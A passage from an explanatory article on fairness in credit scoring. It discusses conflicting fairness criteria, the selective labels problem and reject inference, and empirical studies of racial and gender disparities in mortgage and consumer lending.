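They also object that a group's error rates can change even if the lender's decisions about existing applicants do not. If 500 more people who were certain to default applied from group A and the lender rejected them all, the group's false positive rate would fall from 6.6% to 3.4%. A gap in error rates also does not show that a model predicts less accurately for one group. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel could predict violent reoffending about equally well for Black and White defendants, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

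On this view, the impossibility results are less troubling, because they mostly show that several flawed criteria are incompatible. In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that popular fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning another available policy would be better for everyone concerned.

### What if the scores leave something out?

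The argument for a single cut-off depends on accurate scores, and calibration does not guarantee accuracy. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood. The scores are calibrated if Black and White people from the same neighbourhood default equally often, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods.

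In the worked example, suppose the lender gives everyone in the top three bands their group's average score across those bands. The 600 people in group A now score 0.72, and the 900 in group B score 0.88. These scores are still calibrated. At a cut-off of 0.80, however, group A gets no loans instead of 300, while group B gets 900 instead of 800. The lender's profit falls from 625G to 375G, so it has a financial reason to avoid this, but only if it knows about the loss.

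Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that lenders should use all the predictive information they have. That is reasonable but hard to check, because, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot tell from scores and outcomes alone whether a lender lacked information or deliberately ignored it. Statistical controls may also hide discrimination. According to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), an analysis of redlining that controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the lender discriminates by neighbourhood.

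The missing information may be group membership. Coots and colleagues built a model from an online lender's data without using race or gender, and it overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. A single cut-off on such scores holds women to a stricter standard than men. The most accurate score may therefore have to use race or gender, which lenders leave out to comply with the law.

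### Do accurate scores justify unequal results?

Even a perfectly accurate score may reflect past injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending rates are a product of social and economic discrimination. They argue that this does not make estimates of a person's current risk wrong, and that changing the scores may not be the best way to help. This is a good answer to the charge that the scores are inaccurate, but it doesn't settle who should bear the cost of a higher default risk when earlier exclusion helped to cause it.

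The mathematical case for a single cut-off also includes only the immediate effects of each decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that lending preferentially to minorities might eventually distribute wealth more productively and counteract past under-investment. If such lending also brought the groups' base rates closer together, the criteria would conflict less.

Base rates can be misleading because the recorded outcome may be wrong. Chouldechova warns that courts observe arrests rather than crimes, so a fairness test may mislead if the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. Lenders have a similar problem because they never observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

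### Ancestry or wealth?

Hardt and colleagues' example of two imaginary lenders, one using ancestry and the other wealth, shows why statistics alone cannot settle these disagreements. In the ancestry case, a marker is +1 for everyone in group B and −1 for everyone in group A. In group B, 88% would repay, compared with 12% in group A. Each applicant also has a financial record, a number drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default. The best possible score, s, is the record plus the marker, and the probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2s)).

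Suppose two applicants both have a financial record of 0.5. The applicant from group B scores 1.5 and has a 95% chance of repaying, while the applicant from group A scores −0.5 and has a 27% chance. If the lender requires at least an 80% chance of repayment, it approves the first applicant and rejects the second purely because of their ancestry.

In the wealth case, s is the applicant's wealth, and the same formula gives the probability of repayment. Hardt and colleagues choose each group's distribution of wealth so that the two lenders' statistics are identical. The lender again approves an applicant with a score of 1.5 and rejects one with a score of −0.5, but here the applicants differ in wealth.

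Whether the remedy is appropriate also depends on the case. Subtracting the marker from s makes the score satisfy equalised odds in both cases. In the ancestry case, this removes the profiling by leaving only the financial record. In the wealth case, it raises every score in group A by 1 and lowers every score in group B by 1. An applicant from group A then ranks above an equally wealthy applicant from group B, although both are equally likely to repay.

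Access to the lender's data may not resolve the question. If wealth always equals the financial record plus the marker, data on all three are consistent with either explanation. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know what causes people to repay.

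## Can error rates be measured when rejected applicants never reveal whether they would repay?

Equal opportunity and equalised odds both depend on whether applicants would repay a loan, which a lender learns only for those it approves. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which applicants have a recorded outcome, or "label". Demographic parity avoids the problem because measuring it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group.

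### What a lender's own records show

In the worked example, a lender using a cut-off of 0.80 rejects 700 people in group A. Of these, 205 would have repaid, but the lender cannot tell this from its records.

If the lender leaves out the rejected applicants, it measures a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, because it approved everyone it knows to have repaid. The actual rates are 56.4% and 91.9%.

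Testing a new rule on old loans can also misstate the gap in approval rates between groups, though this error is less obvious. Suppose the lender considers approving only the highest band. Among past borrowers who repaid, the new rule would approve 95 of 265 in group A (36%) and 570 of 740 in group B (77%), a gap of 41 points. Among all applicants who would repay, the rates are 20% and 71%, a gap of 51 points. The lender cannot test a more generous rule at all, because nobody in the lower two bands has a loan.

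Without further assumptions, the lender can learn very little about the true positive rates from its records. If none of the 700 rejected people in group A would have repaid, the group's rate is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 265/965, or 27%. The same reasoning gives a range of 79% to 100% for group B, so the lender cannot even tell which group has the higher rate.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

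Credit analysts have long tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods, each of which requires a different assumption.

| Method | Treatment of rejected applicants | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as defaulters | Counts every rejected applicant as a default | The lender never rejects anyone who would repay |
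| Extrapolation | Applies a model trained on past borrowers | Rejected applicants repay as often as borrowers with the same file |
| Parcelling | Sorts them by score and assigns each range a default rate, usually above that of borrowers | The lender guesses the right increase |
| Reweighting | Leaves them out, but gives more weight to borrowers who resemble them | Every kind of rejected applicant has counterparts among borrowers |
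| Heckman-type models | Models approval and repayment together | Unrecorded factors follow a particular statistical distribution |

A lender can estimate the true positive rate by extrapolation. It adds up the estimated repayment probabilities of the applicants it approved and divides by the sum for all applicants. With the correct probabilities, this gives 265/470, or 56%, for group A. If the lender thinks 40% of the third band would repay, when the correct figure is 55%, it estimates 62% for group A and 94% for group B. If it thinks 70% would repay, it estimates 51% and 90%. The same mistake shifts the estimate about three times as much for group A, because the lender rejected more of that group.

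*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) sets out two conditions for extrapolation to work. First, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the lender's decision must be unrelated to whether they would repay. A loan officer who rejects people because of a court judgment that never enters the data breaks this condition. Second, every kind of applicant must have some chance of getting a loan, which a strict cut-off rules out. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that in 2014 the lowest credit score among funded loans on the platform Lending Club was 662, and that 66% of the applications it declined had lower scores. Predicting whether those applicants would repay requires extrapolating from borrowers with higher scores.

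Checking the result is also difficult. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scoring model for small Malaysian businesses that was trained on approved applicants and then applied to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 97% of them high risk, and the paper takes this as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine risk. But there were no repayment outcomes for these applicants, so the 97% figure shows only that the model's ratings are consistent with the earlier decisions.

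Kozodoi and colleagues had a better test because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random, including people it would normally reject. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers it approved in the usual way. The researchers trained models on the ordinary data and tested them on the random sample. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter.

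A model that ignored rejected applicants scored 0.798. Labelling them all as defaulters reduced the score to 0.668, while parcelling and reweighting raised it only to 0.804. The researchers' own method, which labels only some of the rejected applicants, scored 0.817. It leaves out those who are very unlike past borrowers and those for whom a simple model's prediction is uncertain. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, take a similar approach.

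Kozodoi and colleagues had more success estimating a model's accuracy. They randomly assigned each rejected applicant an outcome based on an existing risk score, calculated the model's accuracy, and averaged the results over many repetitions. This cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. A lender could estimate each group's true positive rate in the same way, but the estimates would be wrong if the existing score misjudged one group's rejected applicants more than the other's.

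Little evidence exists on how reject inference affects fairness. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract that proposes to study this with Lending Club data, warns that the methods could amplify bias if a protected group makes up a large share of rejected applicants.

### Selective labels at an Australian bank

Coston and colleagues used 7,414 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019 to examine how missing repayment outcomes affect fairness measurements. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of applications and received 19.7% of funded loans.

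Nobody knew whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. They used a fifth of the data to estimate each applicant's chances of funding and of default, then used those chances to draw a random decision and outcome for everyone else. They trained models as though they knew the outcomes only for funded applicants, and tested the models on everyone.

Coston and colleagues measured the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions. For every model, the gap was smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants. A lender that checked only its borrowers would therefore have underestimated the disparity. Models that used extrapolation were more accurate across all applicants than models trained only on funded loans. They could also be adjusted to reduce the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

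The simulation shows that extrapolation can work when its assumptions hold, but it does not test whether they hold at the bank, because the researchers generated unfunded applicants' outcomes from the repayment patterns of funded ones.

### Bounds on the unknown rates

A lender that doubts these assumptions can relax them and accept a range instead of a single estimate. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, compares people with the same recorded characteristics and limits how much the odds of an outcome may differ between those whose outcomes are known and those whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose half of the approved applicants with certain characteristics repay. If the odds of repayment differ by at most a factor of two, between one third and two thirds of the rejected applicants with the same characteristics would have repaid. The lender has to justify the factor from outside knowledge,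 and collecting more data on approved applicants does not narrow the range.

Learning some of the missing outcomes reduces the uncertainty about error rates, especially if the lender chooses them well. Mansouri hid known loan repayment outcomes, then revealed those that would reduce the uncertainty most. Revealing 16% of them removed about 61% of the uncertainty, while revealing the same share at random removed 16%. These figures are for a model's average error in its worst cases and may differ for true positive rates.

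Even modest doubt about the assumptions can leave a lender with few firm conclusions. Bücker studied a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Nine characteristics appeared to predict repayment among existing customers. Bücker then allowed that good applicants might have been up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad applicants with the same recorded details. Only one characteristic, being in the lowest credit-bureau class, still clearly predicted repayment in the same direction.

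Statisticians sometimes avoid such bounds by finding a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but did not affect the lender's decision. Bücker argues that a lender's own data are unlikely to contain one, because a lender that wants to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps. An earlier analysis of the German data by Bücker and colleagues used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address as the shadow variable. This had little effect on the bank's decisions, but it was also almost useless for predicting repayment.

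### Why retraining may not correct the errors

A lender that retrains only on its own loans gets no repayment data about the people it rejects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formally describes this cycle, in which the lender scores applicants, approves those above the cut-off, and observes only the approved applicants' outcomes before choosing its next model.

Suppose the lender in the worked example mistakenly believes that 75% of group A's second band would repay, when the true figure is 85%. It rejects all 200 of these applicants, so it never sees evidence that it is wrong, and it loses 50G of profit in every round. If it makes the opposite mistake and believes that 85% of the third band would repay, it lends to 300 people, sees 135 of them default, and corrects its estimate. Excessive pessimism about a group can therefore last much longer than excessive optimism.

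Formal models reach similar conclusions. In *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025), a lender that never experiments can set its cut-off too high and approve too few people from minority groups. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a mainstream bank that competes with a more expensive subprime bank. If the mainstream bank rejects an applicant who then takes a subprime loan, it does not learn how that person repays, so its beliefs about the applicant's group may change slowly.

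Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining, with the same mix of applicants each time. The model improved as loans accumulated but never matched one trained on every applicant's outcome. At the same approval rates, its borrowers' default rate averaged about 6 percentage points higher. The lender would have noticed little wrong, because tests on its past borrowers predicted a default rate of 1.4% when the true rate for new applicants was about 21%.

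Reject inference does not necessarily break the cycle. Bücker, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that using it in repeated retraining can raise a model's overall accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases the model identifies, falls sharply.

### Approving a random few

A lender can learn directly whether rejected applicants would repay by approving some of them at random. If a loan officer chose which ones to approve, the officer might pick the most promising, who would not be representative.

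The cost of experimenting depends on how far below the cut-off the lender goes. In the worked example, approving a random 10% of all rejected applicants adds 90 loans and reduces expected profit from 625G to 400G. Most of the loss comes from the lowest band. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* therefore proposes limiting how often the lender experiments and setting a floor below which it never does. In the example, experimenting only in the third band adds 40 loans and reduces expected profit by 50G.

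An experiment this small gives only a rough estimate. It includes 30 people from group A, so the margin of error for the third band's repayment rate is about 18 percentage points. Even if the lender knew the rate in the lowest band, it could only say that group A's true positive rate was between about 51% and 64%. It would have to run the experiment for longer, or spend more, to find out whether a small gap between the groups was real.

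Monedo's trial gives a rough idea of the cost of approving loans at random. For their profit calculations, Kozodoi and colleagues assume a $375 loan at 17.33% interest. If the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, a randomly approved loan earns about $59 less than one approved in the usual way. For 1,967 loans, the difference is about $117,000. The loan terms are based on US data, so Monedo's actual cost may have been quite different.

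In simulations from *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a learning algorithm given only approved applicants' outcomes achieved the same equality of opportunity as one given everyone's. However, the simulated applicants differed only in their group and a credit score from 1 to 10, which makes learning much easier than in a real market.

Experiments also affect the borrowers in them. Some benefit from a loan they would not otherwise have received, but 45% of those in the third band default and damage their credit records. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that learning by exploration can raise ethical concerns, as when a coin flip decides who gets bail.

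### Other lenders' records and changes in strictness

Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and credit bureaus record whether they repay. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used such records to study US mortgage applicants. They linked credit files for 50 million people to property records and demographic data. When a lender had rejected a mortgage applicant, Blattner and Nelson checked whether that person defaulted on another loan, such as a car loan.

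Among people who got a mortgage, defaults on other loans were closely related to defaults on the mortgage. The method assumes that this is also true of people who did not get one. It does not work for applicants who have no other loans, and these may be the people lenders know least about.

Blattner and Nelson also used changes in banks' lending standards. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators examine whether banks serve their local communities, including poorer areas. Banks tend to lend more just before an examination, so some applicants get a mortgage they would have been refused a few months earlier. The default rate among these extra borrowers shows how risky applicants near the cut-off are.

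Suppose the lender in the worked example temporarily approves 40 more people from group A's third band, and 22 of them repay. This suggests a repayment rate of 55% for applicants just below the usual cut-off. The estimate is valid only if the timing of the examination affects how strict the lender is, but not who applies or how well they can repay. It also doesn't apply to the lowest band, which the lender still rejects.

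### Why minority applicants' scores are less reliable

Blattner and Nelson used these methods to test whether credit scores predict default equally well for different groups. When they used defaults on other loans, the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

They then built a statistical model of mortgage lending in which a lender sees a credit score and other information but not the applicant's true risk. They fitted it to approval rates, credit scores and defaults, including those of the extra borrowers approved before examinations. In the fitted model, the random error in minority applicants' credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores.

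Random errors do not cancel out when a lender uses a cut-off. Suppose the average applicant in both groups falls 10 points short of the cut-off, and one applicant in each group scores 30 points above average. The less reliable the score, the closer the lender's estimate should be to the group average. If the score's random error has the same standard deviation as applicants' true creditworthiness, the lender should count half of the 30 points. This puts the applicant 15 points above average, which is enough for approval. If the error is 2.2 times as large, the lender should count only about 17%, or 5 points, and reject the applicant.

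Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally reliable would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half, even if the groups' default risks stayed the same. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose true risk already justified approval. Blattner and Nelson assume that risk and errors both follow a bell curve, and they leave out changes in interest rates and competition between lenders.

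A better algorithm would not by itself close the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave minority borrowers more weight in training, and tried machine-learning methods with hundreds of variables, but none of these helped much. About half of the gap was due to what was in people's credit files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults. A model that relies only on these files must give two people with identical short files the same score, even if their true risks differ.

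These applicants have credit scores, so the problem extends beyond the few adults with no credit file. It can also sustain itself, because people who are refused credit have fewer chances to build a record that would help them later.

### Which default counts?

Even for approved applicants, the recorded outcome may not be the one lenders want to predict. Lenders want to know whether someone will repay the new loan, but credit scores usually predict default on any account, which was far more common than default on a new loan in the 2003 data.

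This can distort a comparison between groups. In the worked example, 205 of the people rejected in group A would have repaid. Suppose 100 of them have an unpaid phone bill and therefore count as defaulters. The measured true positive rate for group A is then 265/370, or 72%, instead of 56%. The lender appears fairer only because some of the creditworthy people it rejected are counted as defaulters. The time period matters too, since someone who defaults after a year counts as a repayer in data that cover only the first five months.

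Records may also be less complete for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson found that part of the gap in accuracy remained after they accounted for the contents of credit files, mainly among people with no recorded defaults. They suggest that the remaining gap may partly reflect differences in how lenders report defaults and in how predictable default is.

A credit score can cause some of the defaults it predicts. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) studied a 14-day cut-off that affects whether a lender's credit check counts separately in a person's score. An extra counted check lowered the score by five points on average. This had no effect on defaults among people with clean records, but it raised the default rate among people with earlier problems by 3.2 percentage points over two years. For the latter group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least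 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. A lender that treats such defaults as evidence of an applicant's original risk will overestimate that risk.

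## What do studies of real loans find about differences between groups?

In 2023 US lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants for a standard mortgage to buy a home, compared with 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of other White applicants. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the records that mortgage lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which include applicants' race.

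Researchers have three main ways to test whether a gap between groups is unfair. They can compare raw approval rates, compare applicants with similar risk, or check how profitable the loans turned out to be. These tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same lender.

### Raw approval gaps

Analysts often summarise a raw gap as an adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. This ratio can make a gap look small. For Black mortgage applicants in 2023 it was 0.89 (83.4%/94.2%), although lenders rejected them almost three times as often as White applicants.

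The ratio shows how unevenly lenders distribute loans and requires no repayment data, but it can't show why the distribution is uneven. In the worked example, the ratio is only 0.375 (30% divided by 80%), even though the lender applies the same cut-off to two groups with equally accurate scores. The ratio also leaves out people who never apply, so a lender could improve its ratio by discouraging weaker applicants from group A.

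### Comparing applicants with similar risk

A regression can estimate how much of the gap remains among applicants with the same recorded risk. The result depends heavily on what the records contain. Until 2018, HMDA data lacked credit scores and other facts that lenders rely on, so researchers using the data could not tell how much of the gap those facts would explain.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the fuller, confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average than White applicants' scores.

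All of these applications had gone through one of three automated underwriting systems. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, each run one, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) runs the third. The software recommends for or against approval without using race or neighbourhood, but a human underwriter at the lender makes the final decision. The researchers could therefore compare the lender's decision with a race-blind recommendation on the same application.

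| What the comparison holds equal | Black–White gap in denials | Hispanic–White gap in denials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, income, loan size, lender and other details | 2 points | 1 point |

The last row may still overstate unequal treatment, because underwriters see information that HMDA omits, such as an applicant's savings. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this using the software's recommendations. The software is not given race, so if it still recommends against Black applicants more often after all these adjustments, they must look riskier in data that it has and the researchers lack. The remaining gap in its recommendations was 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and almost zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

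Bhutta and colleagues then compared the 100 largest lenders. Lenders that were stricter with White applicants also had larger unexplained gaps, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. They conclude that strict standards on risks missing from the data explain at least part of the remaining gap. This is plausible, especially because the stricter lenders' loans performed better than their recorded risk would suggest. However, a lender that rejects more people has more opportunities to reject them unfairly, so the pattern does not rule out discrimination.

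Using the same method on detailed loan files from the early 1990s, Munnell and colleagues found a much larger gap, with lenders denying Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than comparable White applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the decline since then to better compliance with fair lending law. Some more recent studies also report gaps of 7 to 10 points, but they did not adjust for credit scores. In one of these studies, Giacoletti and colleagues still attribute at least half of the 7-point gap to unequal treatment, based on how the timing of loans within each month differed by race.

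HMDA data from 2020 gave a similar result to the 2018–2019 data. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* describes a study by Popick, who found that recorded differences between applicants explained about 70% of the denial gap for conventional loans. Black and Hispanic applicants still had denial rates 2 to 3 percentage points higher than White applicants.

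A small adjusted gap is evidence that lenders treat people with similar files similarly, but it doesn't show that the files are fair or that lenders' standards are necessary. Bhutta and colleagues point out that many lenders set stricter rules than the government software, even though the government carries most of the risk, and that these rules may affect minority applicants most.

Regression is even less informative about a fully automated lender. If a model does not use race, and an auditor adjusts for everything the model does use, the regression will show no effect of race on the decisions. Coots and colleagues note that this holds even if the model consistently misjudges one group's risk.

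### Do minority borrowers pay more for the same mortgage?

Approved borrowers can still face unequal prices. Government-backed mortgages make this easier to study, because the lender bears little or no credit risk and so has little reason to charge riskier borrowers more.

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared borrowers of equivalent risk who had such mortgages. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The estimated cost to them was more than $450 million a year.

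The difference between groups persisted in online lending. On mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps at financial technology ("fintech") lenders were similar to those at other lenders. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps than other lenders on FHA loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019. A widely quoted 2019 draft of the study reported that the gap was 40% smaller at fintech lenders than at face-to-face lenders, but the published abstract does not make that general claim.

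Other economists doubt that the interest rate reflects the full price of a loan. Borrowers can pay "points", an upfront fee that buys a lower rate, so two people with different rates may have equally good deals. Hollier (2020) reported in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown* that Federal Reserve economists had found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher but also paid fewer points, which offset the difference.

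In their 2018–2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues also found unexplained differences in interest rates of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Upfront fees were also higher, by $40 and $80 respectively. The dispute is partly about whether a borrower who chose to pay fewer points has really paid more. Small differences on each loan can also add up to a large sum across a market this size.

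### Checking profits instead of decisions

Researchers can also apply Becker's outcome test to profits instead of default rates. If a lender makes more money on loans to one group, it has probably charged that group too much or held it to too high a standard. Using profits largely avoids inframarginality if the lender prices each loan by risk, because every loan should then earn roughly the expected return.

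Coots and colleagues did this for 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. Outside researchers rarely see all of a lender's data, but they had every variable in the platform's underwriting model, as well as borrowers' monthly payments. They pooled each group's payments and calculated the internal rate of return, which is the annual interest rate at which the present value of those payments equals the amount lent. The return is zero if the lender only gets its money back.

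| Borrowers | Average annual percentage rate | Share who defaulted | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers on the platform paid higher interest rates than White borrowers, but they also defaulted more often, and the extra interest did not cover the extra defaults. Their rates were therefore lower than their risk would have justified. Women paid almost the same rates as men but defaulted less often, so lending to them was more profitable.

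Risk aversion does not explain the results. It might lead a lender to accept lower returns on safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform aimed for higher returns on its riskier loans.

Coots and colleagues also considered whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and so accepted only good offers. Using 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan first requested. The gaps between groups stayed about the same. This estimate relies on data from people who accepted loans, so it is less certain than the returns in the table.

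### How a race-blind model misjudges risk

The better explanation is that the platform's risk estimates were wrong on average for some groups. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on a one-year loan and loses everything if the borrower defaults. If it expects 10% of borrowers to default, it must charge 20% interest, because 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08. If 13% of group A and 9% of group B actually default, the lender earns 4.4% on group A and 9.2% on group B. Group A has therefore received a better deal for its risk, even though the lender offered everyone the same terms.

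The platform would not share its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. The substitute's estimates matched actual default rates for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but were too low for Black borrowers. They were about right for men and slightly too high for women.

The platform's own prices support this finding. The platform charges more when it expects more risk, so borrowers paying the same interest rate should default equally often. But among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The platform's score therefore probably had the same errors as the substitute, although these differences do not prove it.

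Even a carefully built model can make these errors. Two people with the same income and credit history may differ in ways that no lender records, such as whether relatives can help them through a bad month. If such help is less common in one group, a model that ignores group membership will underestimate that group's risk. Coots and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but could not identify the actual cause. Noisy credit files are a separate problem. They make predictions less accurate for individuals but not necessarily wrong on average for a group.

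Adding estimated race and gender made the second model's average default estimates match actual rates for every group, because the model could learn that the same financial details implied different risks in different groups. This barely improved its ability to tell good borrowers from bad ones (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667), so a lender that monitored only AUC would probably not notice the first model's errors.

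With the corrected model, the approval rate would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. It would rise by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for other racial groups. Black borrowers would pay interest rates 0.8 points higher on average, and men 0.3 points higher. The platform could not legally use this model, because fair lending law bars it from using race or gender in its decisions.

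Coots and colleagues cite studies that found similar errors elsewhere. Business credit scores underestimated the risk of late payment for minority owners, and consumer scores overestimated the risk of default for women with subprime credit. Errors in the same direction therefore seem likely to recur, but their size could differ between lenders and types of loan.

The audit covers only one platform, and its main results concern people who received loans. A lender could reject minority applicants at random, offer fair prices to everyone else, and still pass a profit test. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about this platform's prices than about its approvals. The predicted changes in approvals are also less certain than the returns on past loans.

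The platform also had to infer race and gender from names and addresses, and could not infer race for 14.6% of borrowers or gender for 17.0%. Assigning everyone else to their most likely group gave similar results, but errors in the inferences may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that mistakes in BISG estimates of race cut the measured racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%.

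### Why a lender can pass one test and fail another

The 8% lender in the example would pass a regression test, because applicants with identical files pay the same price, but it would fail a profit test, because it earns less on group A. Suppose it then learns each group's true default rate and charges group A 24.1% and group B 18.7%. It now earns 8% on both groups and passes the profit test, but it fails the regression test because it charges people with identical files different prices because of their group.

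This helps explain how Bhutta and colleagues can find slightly higher denial rates for Black applicants while Coots and colleagues find slightly favourable prices for Black borrowers. Bhutta and colleagues count any difference in treatment based on race as discrimination, even if it reflects a real difference in risk. A profit test is designed to detect mistakes and prejudice that cost the lender money, and it can miss cases where a lender uses race to predict risk accurately. The two studies also cover different lenders and products, so their results need not match.

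The conflict with Bartlett and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. A personal lender loses money when borrowers default, so Coots and colleagues ask whether its prices reflect that risk. Bartlett and colleagues study mortgages that the government guarantees, where a borrower's higher risk of default gives the lender much less reason to charge more.

### Looking only at borderline applicants

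Average profits are a poor guide when the lender does not adjust its prices for risk. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* by looking at applicants close to the line between approval and rejection. They studied a UK lender that offered loans of £200 to £2,000 at interest rates averaging about 600%. The company set the terms, but its loan examiners decided which first-time applicants to accept.

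The lender assigned new applicants to its examiners by rotation, so each examiner saw a similar mix of people. If a strict examiner lends to 60 out of 100 applicants and a lenient one lends to 70, the extra 10 borrowers are the borderline cases. If the lenient examiner's loans earn £1,500 more in total, the borderline loans earn £150 each on average. Dobbie and colleagues compared this figure across groups, assuming that lenient examiners would accept everyone a strict examiner would.

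Borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more than borderline applicants born in Britain, or nearly four times as much. Older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. This means the examiners held immigrants and older people to a higher standard than the lender's long-term profits justified. Men and women did not differ significantly. An ordinary comparison of the lender's profits on borrowers suggested much less bias.

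Prejudice does not seem to be the main reason for the bias against immigrants and older applicants. The lender matched foreign-born applicants with examiners from the same ethnic background. It paid examiners a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell if borrowers defaulted in the first few months. But most of the lender's profits came later, from customers who topped up their loans. Immigrants and older people were more likely to miss early payments than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run. When Dobbie and colleagues measured early defaults instead of long-run profits, they found no evidence of bias against either group.

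Automation could remove this bias or repeat it, depending on what the model predicts. A model that predicted long-run profit would have removed the bias and earned the lender about 61% more per borderline applicant. But the examiners' decisions closely matched a rule that minimised early defaults, so a model trained on early defaults would probably have rejected many of the same profitable applicants.

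### Does automation narrow the gaps?

The most favourable evidence for automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government set up in 2020 to help small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed their terms, so lenders did not need to predict who would repay. They still had to decide whom to serve first, because many received far more applications than they could handle.

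In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used names and locations to estimate the business owner's race for 4.2 million of these loans. Fintech lenders, the most automated group, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned firms. The share was 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks.

These lenders may have attracted different customers, so a better comparison follows the same banks over time. Several small banks handed the processing of applications to a software company partway through the programme. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks, from 4.4%. About 4.3 points of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for loan size, location and other features of the firms. Automation made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks reach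 customers far from their branches, but it also seems to have reduced discrimination by staff. Automation had a larger effect in places with more hostility towards Black people.

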